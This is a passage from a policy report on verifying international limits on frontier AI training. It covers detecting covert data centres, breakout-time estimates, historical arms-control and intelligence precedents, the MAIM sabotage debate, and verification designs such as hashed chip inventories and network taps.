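Human sources would matter even more if the agreement restricted research as well as compute, because a few dozen researchers with a modest number of chips leave little that satellites could detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such limits, including a group of methods for finding covert projects.

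### The classified site that everyone can see

Finding a hidden data centre is strong evidence of cheating, because the state should have declared it. If the state never denied having a classified data centre, finding it proves very little, especially if the treaty exempts intelligence work, and the other side still needs to know what the computers are doing.

Anyone can buy a picture of the NSA's data centre in Utah, for example, and its power supply limits it to around 46,000 H100s. With that many chips, the agency could finish a training run the size of Grok 3's in about four months. Chinese officials could therefore rule out a much larger run in that building, but not one of that size. They also could not tell from outside whether the building held AI chips or mostly storage.

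Chips in a training run tend to work and pause together, so their power use follows a more regular pattern than that of chips answering users' questions. Parshall reports that grid measurements taken some way from the building that houses the chips can reveal the difference. A foreign service would first need access to those measurements, and a state that expected such monitoring could try to disguise the pattern.

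Outsiders learn most while a site is under construction. According to the Federation of American Scientists, pictures of an unfinished hall can show how many rows of racks it will hold. At nuclear sites, IAEA inspectors also compare the plans with the building during construction and look for hidden rooms and pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. Once the site is roofed and guarded, only an insider, a hacker or an invited inspector can find out what happens inside.

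Scher and Thiergart therefore advise governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities. But in the United States, the Pentagon's budget plans and NSPM-11 both call for new high-security AI data centres.

### How long would a secret project take?

Breakout time is how long a state would need to finish a forbidden project once it began. For a training run, it is the number of operations divided by the useful speed of the cluster. Suppose the state has already installed the chips, they never stop, and each H100-equivalent achieves 40% of its peak 8-bit speed:

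Breakout time = operations ÷ (chips × 8 × 10¹⁴ per second)

| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | 10²⁴ operations | A run the size of Grok 3's | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Two weeks | 16 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 35 hours | 19 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 3.5 hours | 8 weeks | 5 months |

If the limit is 10²⁴ operations, as Scher and colleagues propose, there is almost no point in trying to catch a run in progress, so services would have to find the chips before it began. A limit near the size of Grok 3's run would give them 19 months to find a cluster of 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites can reliably spot. They would have longer if the state also had to build a new data centre, since most take 18 to 30 months from plan to opening.

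No state would start a 16-year training run, because a run started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. Parshall uses a standard formula in which the longest run worth starting, in years, is one divided by the combined yearly growth rates of algorithmic efficiency, spending and hardware performance per dollar. That limit is about four and a half months at today's rates, and would be about two years under a strict treaty that slowed all three. A successful treaty would therefore make slow, small secret projects more worthwhile.

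Better algorithms also shorten the breakout time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued under the treaty, then a year from now the same 10,000 chips could do in about six months what would take them 19 months today.

Detecting a hidden project is useful only if it leaves time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it resumes two years into the pause, it needs less than six months, because both countries have kept adding compute. After about 19 months in the paper's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the price of monitoring delays that point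 to nearly 32 months.

Gan, an economist, presents these figures as illustrations, and they depend on compute doubling every six months. A treaty that also capped chip production would give the services more time.

### Combining several methods

No single method is foolproof, but *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares a combination of them to slices of Swiss cheese, in which the solid parts of one slice cover the holes in another. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one finds the project is:

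P = 1 − ∏(1 − p)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the methods' chances of failure together. The table applies this to a one-year search for a cluster of about 10,000 chips. All the individual chances are guesses.

| Method | Average state | Careful state | Careless state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 20% | 5% | 35% |
| Electricity records | 20% | 5% | 35% |
| Chip records | 40% | 10% | 70% |
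| Interception and hacking | 20% | 5% | 35% |
| Human sources | 40% | 10% | 70% |
| At least one | 82% | 31% | 98% |

The 82% figure is too high because the methods tend to fail together. A state that keeps its team small is harder for both spies and eavesdroppers to detect. One that uses an existing site and chips it bought before the treaty also makes satellites and chip records less useful. Suppose the cheating state is equally likely to be careful or careless, and each method's average chance of success stays the same. The chance that at least one method succeeds then falls to 64%, because the careful state often escapes them all, and catching the careless state with several methods counts the same as catching it with one.

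A second year of searching also helps less when some states hide their projects more carefully than others. If each year were an independent attempt, the chance of detection would rise to 97% after two years. With the even mix of careful and careless states, it rises only to 76%, because a project still hidden after the first year almost certainly belongs to a careful state.

Baker and colleagues call their six layers largely independent, but three of them depend on people, and a small, loyal team would weaken all three. The AI Futures Project's Plan A imagines a verified pause agreed by the United States and China. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that many of the AI Futures team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

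Detection does not have to be certain to deter cheating. In the simple model that Parshall uses, a rational state cheats only if:

P(caught) < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain and the penalty are equal, a 50% chance of getting caught is enough to deter a state from cheating. But a state that knows it is careful, and puts its chance of getting caught at 31%, would cheat for a gain worth less than half the penalty. A government that expected a frontier model to decide its rivalry with another power would probably value the model far more than that.

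### What earlier searches found

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most discouraging precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, largely through Biopreparat, an organisation that also did civilian medical work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence suspected the laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued about the cause for years.

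Satellites could photograph the laboratories of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, but a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. The West learned the programme's real size only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Biopreparat had employed roughly 30,000 people. If each had a 0.5% chance per year of talking to a foreign service, about 150 would have done so annually. But most did not know the whole purpose of their work, and few could travel. A modern state could restrict its AI engineers in the same way.

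Iraq's nuclear programme shows what inspectors can miss when they check only what a state declares. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre and found the declared material in order, while Iraq secretly enriched uranium in other buildings there and at sites the inspectors never saw. Iraq used calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had abandoned as inefficient after the Second World War, while Western intelligence services were mainly watching for centrifuge parts. American planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the bombing began in January 1991, but inspectors later found more than 20 sites.

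After the war, an Iraqi defector described the calutrons, and American satellite images helped direct inspectors to them. In June 1991 the inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Before the war, the services had all made the same wrong assumption about how Iraq would enrich uranium, so having more of them did not help. Analysts who expect a secret AI project to fill a vast hall with Nvidia chips could make a similar mistake.

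The IAEA did better in North Korea, which declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and sent the samples to laboratories. Plutonium gradually decays into americium, so the proportion of americium shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several occasions over about three years, which showed that the declaration was false. The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two suspected waste sites, which showed inspectors where to look next. North Korea had covered one of the sites with soil and trees.

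North Korea refused to open the sites and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Early detection did not stop it from testing a bomb in 2006. AI inspectors would also have no equivalent of the americium test, because a chip carries no physical trace of the models it has trained.

These cases changed nuclear inspections. Many states have since accepted Additional Protocols, which require them to declare certain non-nuclear buildings as well, such as those next to nuclear sites, and to let inspectors in (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023). An AI agreement could similarly cover large buildings with the power and cooling to run AI chips, even if the state had declared no chips there.

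Services can also report weapons that do not exist. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on an Iraqi exile in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. The officials also said that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. International inspectors had returned to Iraq, and on 7 March the head of the IAEA told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence of this. He was right, but the invasion began less than two weeks later.

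## How could intelligence services undermine an oversight regime?

Inspectors would need intelligence services to help them find hidden AI projects, but the services also do other work for their governments. A service might use an inspection as cover for ordinary spying, weaken the monitoring equipment, steal what the inspectors learn, or tell them only what suits its government. Services have done something like each of these before. Some of the damage in those cases came from deliberate policy and the rest from suspicion, which can harm an agreement even when the service is innocent.

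### Spying under cover of inspection

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no spies or satellites of its own, so it borrowed technicians, equipment and information from governments, above all the United States.

American intelligence services used UNSCOM's access to eavesdrop on Iraq in two operations. UNSCOM's leaders knew about Shake the Tree, which picked up the radio messages Iraqis used to hide weapons from inspectors. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) revealed the other, which they did not know about. UNSCOM had cameras watching Iraqi factories and laboratories, and from March 1996 the cameras sent pictures to Baghdad by radio. The American technicians who installed and maintained the system were intelligence operatives.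 They hid antennas in it and intercepted ordinary Iraqi army communications, which helped American military planners but had little to do with banned weapons.

Officials told Gellman that they had accepted the risk of discrediting arms control because the stakes were high and discovery seemed unlikely. They also wanted a source of intelligence that did not depend on the UN's plans. The CIA reportedly told Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy head, about the operation so that the staff would not interfere. It did not tell Rolf Ekeus or Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM in those years. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed the transmissions. Britain intercepted his report, and in May 1997 GCHQ asked the NSA for an explanation but got none.

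Gellman's sources were anonymous, and Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi agents often took the relay stations apart. But American spokesmen stopped repeating their earlier denials. A White House spokesman insisted that the United States had acted only to support UNSCOM, yet would not discuss whether UNSCOM knew, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

The spying did not itself end the inspections, but the newspaper stories about it made a return harder. UNSCOM left Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and the main stories appeared the following January and March. Iraq had long said that the inspectors were spies, and it could now cite the *Washington Post* as support. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. Butler, Ekeus and Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General,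 worried that the affair would make it harder to verify other agreements.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC. The American delegate said that Iraq did not deserve the benefit of the doubt, given its history of "cheat and retreat" (United Nations, 1999). China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained, and Iraq kept UNMOVIC out until November 2002. Iraq might have refused to admit inspectors anyway, but the spying gave it a respectable reason to do so.

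A UN panel of 20 people, including Duelfer, had suggested how to prevent a repeat. Its Brazilian chairman, Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels*, sent the Security Council its advice:

- The UN should employ inspectors directly where it can, instead of borrowing them free of charge from governments, and bind them with enforceable contracts.
- It should buy monitoring technology independently, set specifications for the equipment and arrange for qualified people to maintain it.
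- Its relationship with intelligence services "should be one-way only". Inspectors can receive tips and ask questions about them, but they do not supply intelligence in return.
- Nobody should use the monitoring system for any purpose that the Security Council has not approved.

This is the best available reply to the UNSCOM problem, but it has a drawback. A service that gets nothing back may never learn whether its tips were right, so it has less reason to offer them. It is also harder for rules to end suspicion of spying than to end the spying itself. When UNMOVIC's inspectors arrived in Baghdad, their head, Hans Blix, said he could not rule out spies on his team, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy.

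AI inspections would tempt spies more than the UN's inspections in Iraq did. The UN's equipment there was useful to spies because some of it stood near army communications. An AI inspectorate might want devices inside the buildings where a rival trains its best models.

### Equipment that a rival may have weakened

Governments have good reason to doubt security equipment from abroad. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. They ensured they could read messages sent on many of the machines. The BND gave up its stake in the early 1990s, but the CIA kept its own until 2018. The *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the ownership in 2020, using the agencies' internal histories.

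Customers trusted Crypto AG partly because it was based in neutral Switzerland. The Soviet Union and China never bought its machines. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying, although he apparently knew nothing about the CIA's involvement. Many governments kept buying the machines even after newspapers reported suspicions in the 1990s.

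A published standard can raise the same doubts. Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker cannot guess. In 2006 NIST, the American standards agency, approved a method of generating them called Dual_EC_DRBG. Its fixed constants came from the NSA. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a matching secret that would let them predict the numbers, though they could not show that anyone had done so.

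In 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened encryption standards, citing documents leaked by its former contractor Edward Snowden. Suspicion fell on Dual_EC_DRBG, a standardized method for generating random numbers. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make the method the default in a widely used product. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. The US standards agency NIST told people to stop using the method and later withdrew it. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, found that intruders had modified the same method in its products for their own use, so a weakness that one service plants for itself can end up helping others.

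The suspicion also damaged later American proposals. The NSA asked the International Organization for Standardization to approve two new ciphers, Simon and Speck. Experts from several countries, including American allies such as Germany and Japan, feared that the agency knew how to break them. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions in 2017, and the organization rejected the rest in 2018. Nobody has published evidence of a hidden weakness in either cipher.

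China's dispute with Nvidia began with suspicion alone. In July 2025, weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain possible "backdoors" in the chip. The regulator cited American politicians' calls for advanced chips to report their location. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to stop work on it.

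China has published no proof of an H20 backdoor and wanted customers for Huawei, so its accusation may have been partly a pretext, but it was not absurd. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were in packaging and servers, not chips, but that would have reassured few Chinese buyers.

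Americans have similar fears about Chinese equipment. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) warn that many American data centres rely on Chinese-made components that could be used for surveillance or sabotage. The brothers run Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security.

This history is a serious problem for proposals to build verification into AI chips. Baker and colleagues think chips that log their own work could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of that work, but they count untrusted suppliers among the approach's severe security problems. China would be relying on chips from Nvidia, which has to obey American law, to report on Chinese data centres. The United States would have the same worry about Huawei's chips.

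Taking chips apart only partly solves this problem. If someone had altered one chip in a thousand, inspectors would have to examine about 3,000 random chips for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If every chip had the same flaw, inspectors would need to examine only one, but they would have to recognise the flaw among tens of billions of transistors. Anyone could read the whole Dual_EC_DRBG standard, yet experts still could not prove whether somebody held the secret needed to exploit it.

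Baker and colleagues recommend open designs that outsiders can vet and better ways to check that a finished chip matches its published design. Designers should also have to show where every constant came from, so that nobody can choose one with a matching secret. Remote off-switches need particular care, because a service that controlled one could shut down a rival's AI industry in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Another option is to leave the chips unmodified and use separate monitoring devices that both sides have checked.

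### Stealing what inspectors learn

An inspectorate would bring together information that states now hold separately, such as where their chips are, what each data centre does and perhaps how their best models work, which could make it a target for espionage. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four men from Russia's GRU with hacking equipment in their car outside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The organisation was analysing the nerve agent used against a former Russian spy in England. A state that learns what inspectors know can also limit its admissions to those facts. In 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents nearly two decades earlier and used them to prepare cover stories.

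AI secrets are also valuable in small pieces. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the techniques and design knowledge that improve models or make them cheaper to train. At the rate algorithms improved between 2012 and 2023, a state that stole two years' worth of insights it lacked would make its chips about eight times as useful.

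A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but an insight exists in code, documents and the heads of everyone who worked on it, and may be short enough to explain in one conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways insights can leak, and the experts they consulted thought human spying was highly feasible even for weaker attackers. An inspector who reads code or questions engineers could therefore learn something valuable without copying a file.

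The study sets out five levels of protection, each matched to a level of attacker. Companies can reach the lowest two with ordinary good practice, and the third adds measures such as formal programmes against disloyal staff. The top two are meant to stop attacks by the most capable states and involve isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and conversations. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help. The study does not say which secrets deserve such protection.

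Security measures strict enough to keep out foreign spies would also keep out foreign inspectors. The officials best able to help a company adopt these measures work for the security services, so a laboratory that adopted them might also become a classified site.

Inspection adds less risk if spies already have the information it would expose. Harris and Harris say that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. They are arguing for a better-protected American project and rely heavily on interviews with unnamed insiders, so this is weak evidence that every laboratory has been penetrated. But if they are roughly right, Chinese inspectors would learn little that Chinese spies could not already get, and the United States would lose less from inspection than it fears.

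The best protection is to tell inspectors whether a site complies without showing them its secrets. Baker and colleagues favour technology that checks models, data and code confidentially, but both sides would have to trust it. An inspectorate can also reduce the damage from a break-in by keeping only the records it needs.

### Choosing what to tell inspectors

Even a service that wants a regime to succeed may hold back some tips to protect its sources. A service may also share intelligence selectively to support a policy its government has already chosen. The best-documented case is Iraq in 2002 and 2003, which involved withheld, exaggerated and mistaken intelligence.

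Before the invasion of Iraq, American officials said they had told UN inspectors about all the most suspicious sites. In 2004 the CIA acknowledged that it had not shared 21 of the 105 sites it considered high or medium priority. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the officials' statements were wrong. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons, so inspectors would not have found any at the 21 sites, but visiting them might have strengthened the case that none existed.

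The British government said in a September 2002 dossier that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The underlying report was apparently about short-range battlefield weapons, but the dossier did not explain this, and some newspapers took the claim to mean missiles that could reach British bases in Cyprus. An official review led by Lord Butler criticised the omission in 2004.

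Much of the error was sincere. The CIA thought Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The IAEA and centrifuge experts at the US Energy Department correctly thought the tubes were for rockets. Services in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had kept some banned weapons. They lost their best source when the inspectors left in 1998, and they filled the gap with assumptions about what Iraq had done before. The spying under UNSCOM's cover may have contributed to the error by making it easier for Iraq to keep inspectors out.

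Inspectors can catch such mistakes if they see the evidence itself. The United States and Britain had said that Iraq tried to buy uranium in Africa. In February 2003 the American government gave the IAEA documents about a supposed sale by Niger, and the agency's experts soon established that the documents were forged. They would have learned much less from a summary. Amorim's panel had recommended that inspectors judge all information strictly by its credibility and relevance. Inspectors can do that better if several governments supply information and if they can buy and interpret satellite pictures themselves.

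The failure in Iraq also made people doubt accurate intelligence. In August 2013 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged it highly likely that the Syrian government had carried out a deadly chemical attack near Damascus. Members of Parliament, many of whom mentioned Iraq, rejected military action by 285 votes to 272. If an American service reported a hidden Chinese data centre, other governments would remember Iraq too, and might wait for proof while the training run finished.

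### Sabotage instead of agreement

Some strategists would rely less on agreements and more on the services' ability to damage a rival's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that:

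1. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, would threaten other states whether or not its owner controlled it. A state in control might develop weapons that could overcome even a nuclear power. A state that lost control would endanger everyone.
2. Rival states will recognise this danger and will damage the project before they let it succeed.
3. They are able to do so. Frontier projects need enormous data centres that are hard to hide or defend. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars.
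4. A state that expects sabotage will not try to gain sole control of superintelligence, so all sides hold back.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists and can keep the peace "without lengthy treaty negotiations". They have little faith in a voluntary pause, because each side would fear the other's secret work. To make the standoff safer, they want states to agree on a scale of responses, from spying through sabotage to military attack. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, avoid fortifying them, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks one that only runs a chatbot.

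*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics, describes the threat of sabotage as a way to obtain enforceable agreements. The basic version of MAIM needs no treaty, but the more stable versions include verification, so MAIM substitutes for agreement mainly at the start.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple model of when a nuclear first strike would pay. The value of winning has to exceed:

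V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the attacker's loss from the attack itself. If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile if victory is worth more than about 12. With a 10% chance, victory would have to be worth more than 910. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make it sensible to wait.

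In the model's race to human-level AI, waiting offers no such safety, because the winner becomes too powerful to punish and the loser also suffers if the winner loses control of its AI. MAIM tries to deter racing states by threatening to punish them before anyone wins. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this reverses nuclear deterrence. Deterrence held in the Cold War because neither side could strike first without facing retaliation, whereas MAIM makes the threat to strike first permanent. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works by pre-emption instead of retaliation, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

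### Would the threat of sabotage work?

AI improves in small steps that are harder to identify than a missile launch. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask which of those steps China is supposed to treat as intolerable. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the point at which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously, which they call an intelligence recursion. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be.

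Full autonomy in AI research is a clearer red line than a term like "human-level AI", but states may approach it gradually. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that using AI agents to build new AI may already be an early step towards it. A foreign service would have to distinguish a laboratory where AI does most of the research from one where AI does all of it, and both might use the same data centre.

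Detecting AI progress is harder than finding large buildings. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres reveal little about new algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. Spying on algorithms could also look like an attempt to steal them, which might provoke a response.

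A rough calculation shows the danger of acting on poor information. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is making a bid for superintelligence. A service would recognise a real bid 80% of the time, but would also mistakenly detect one 10% of the time when there was none. About 70% of its alarms would be false. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but under MAIM governments would be expected to attack in response to those alarms.

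An attack could also start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open the option of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a clear scale of responses would let states begin with mild sabotage and show that they were willing to go further. They also regard a bid for total dominance as an act of aggression, which would make sabotage self-defence.

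Rendall and colleagues are not sure that states would attack at all. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and one nuclear power seems unlikely to attack another over something that looks harmless. The researchers think the temptation would be much stronger if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The threat of attack would therefore be least believable early on, when mild sabotage might be enough, and most believable when both sides were close to panic.

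Sabotage also becomes less effective as developers spread their computing over more sites. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild data centres or move its training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects are still concentrated and vulnerable, and that protecting them would slow a state down. A comment defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states might agree to keep their compute centralised. Such a deal would be an arms control agreement that someone would have to verify.

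Even reliable sabotage might not deter a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having a rival destroy it. In the simple model of cheating described earlier, a state goes ahead if its chance of getting caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). If sabotage takes away only what the state would have given up anyway, the penalty is zero and the state should go ahead unless sabotage is certain to succeed. Wrecked data centres add a penalty, and if they are worth a quarter of the hoped-for gain, sabotage needs an 80% chance of success to deter the state. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat would still be useful if it only slowed the project and pushed it towards safer methods.

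Attacks on inspected sites can undermine inspections, as they did in Iran. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that the IAEA had been inspecting. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency and accused it of preparing the way for the attack. The IAEA could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. A list of the world's large AI data centres would help inspectors, but military planners could also use it to choose targets. States that expected sabotage would have a strong reason to leave data centres off the list.

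Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each make its own projects harder to destroy by hiding, dispersing and defending them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience and does not try to slow AI down. These ideas are less likely to start a war than MAIM, but inspectors would struggle to find hidden and dispersed data centres. In this respect MAIM is easier to combine with oversight, because under it states would leave their data centres visible and unfortified.

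An oversight regime would need both visible data centres, as one plan proposes, and a promise not to attack, as the other does. That promise would be hard to believe because, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, military hackers routinely prepare attacks on their rivals' technology, even when little is at stake.

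## Which designs could bring intelligence services under a regime?

An intelligence service outside the rules could break any limit on AI training without violating the treaty. Drafters therefore need terms that cover the services and that the services' own governments could accept. Four tests help to compare the options:

- Coverage: would the design reveal a forbidden training run on a classified network?
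- Secrecy: could the service keep its sources, targets and methods to itself?
- Credibility: would a rival government believe the result?
- Abuse: how easily could someone use the arrangement to spy or cheat?

### Exempting the services

The simplest design exempts the services and accepts the gap in oversight. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a precedent. It banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground because, as Scher and colleagues note, underground tests were hard to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more than a thousand underground tests. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to stop the two countries from developing new warheads.

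An exemption for intelligence services would probably have similar results. The treaty would restrain companies, which own most of the chips, and would expose no secrets. But it would not cover classified computers, and it would lack credibility because each side would assume the worst about the other's. A government could also abuse the exemption by adding exempt computers whenever it liked. Exemption makes most sense if the services have too few chips to reach the training limit in any reasonable time.

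### Counting chips without seeing their work

A government could instead declare how many AI chips its services have, keep their work secret and promise to stay below a ceiling. Paragraph 14 of the nuclear safeguards agreement, written with submarine fuel in mind, contains a similar arrangement.

The service would not have to reveal all its sites at once. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a way for states to exchange warhead inventories while keeping them secret. A version for AI chips could use hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the file. The exchange could go like this:

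1. The service writes a record for each rack, with its location, its chips' serial numbers and a long random number that prevents guessing.
2. It gives the inspectors only the hashes. The inspectors learn how many racks there are, and the service can no longer change the records unnoticed.
3. The inspectors pick some hashes at random. The service hands over the matching records, and the inspectors visit those racks.

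If the service had falsified one record in twenty, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching a false record. But random checks cannot find a rack that the service left off the list, because it has no hash. Such a rack is also harder to find than smuggled uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border guards can detect nuclear material by its radioactivity, whereas AI chips give off nothing distinctive.

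A count protects secrets well and is simple enough for a rival to believe. It shows how quickly a service could break the training limit, but not whether the service is doing so.

### Managed access and yes-or-no measurements

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The host can protect unrelated secrets through "managed access", which lets it cover equipment, lock away papers, log off computers and limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms of their choice. If the host withholds something, it must try to address the inspectors' concern another way. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it. No member has requested one, so nobody knows how well managed access would work against a hostile state.

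In a classified data centre, inspectors could count racks, check seals and trace cables without looking at a screen. This might reveal a hall full of undeclared chips, but they would be less likely to find a small cluster. If it was in one of twenty rooms and they could enter five, they would have a 25% chance of finding it. They also could not tell what the chips had been calculating the week before.

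A measuring device might answer that question while revealing almost nothing else. The United States, Russia and the IAEA tried this for nuclear weapons in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. They wanted to verify material that the two countries had released from their defence programmes (IAEA, 2001). Some of the plutonium was still shaped as weapon parts, so an ordinary measurement would have revealed details of the warheads' design.

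Engineers therefore designed a device with an "information barrier". Detectors measured the neutrons and gamma rays coming from a closed container. A computer then worked out whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. The inspectors saw only a light for each answer.

Both sides had to trust the device. The owner worried that it might leak secrets, and the inspectors worried that it might show a green light whatever was in the container. They could test it on unclassified samples, but these might be quite unlike a real weapon part. Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, described progress on the concepts and equipment but said that none of the parties had made a legal commitment. The initiative ended in 2002 as politics changed in Washington and Moscow. Scientists kept working on the device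 and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

Such a device leaks very little, since three yes-or-no answers a day for a year come to 1,095 bits, less than 140 characters of text. Applying this approach to AI is difficult because a forbidden training run has no measurable signature as reliable as the gamma rays that plutonium emits at known energies. Power readings can help distinguish training a model from using it, but Baker and colleagues think they are too coarse to show whether a particular training run broke the rules.

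Some uncertainty would remain even with better devices. Persbo and Bjorningstad argue that inspectors may be able to spot a fake warhead, but cannot prove that a warhead is real without opening it and seeing its design. They call the search for absolute confirmation "a fool's errand". VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a warhead exercise for officials that covered how negotiators weigh confidence in the checks against the risk to classified information.

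### Network taps and trusted clusters

To learn what chips have done, inspectors need a record of the data that passed through them. A network tap can make this record. Inspectors could then rerun randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides help to secure, and check whether the results match.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the two states divide the job of guarding a trusted cluster. The inspecting state would supply and protect the computers, so it could rely on their results. The inspected state would control the room around them. It would block radio signals, search people as they left and limit how much information went out, so it could be confident that its data stayed inside.

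Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a tap that contains no processor both sides have to trust. It would sit on every cable between a data centre's chips and the outside world:

1. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers that both sides generate together. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a message.
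2. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator keeps the contents.
3. Optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check the other's equipment.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes, and the operator has to produce the matching data and rerun the work in a secure facility.

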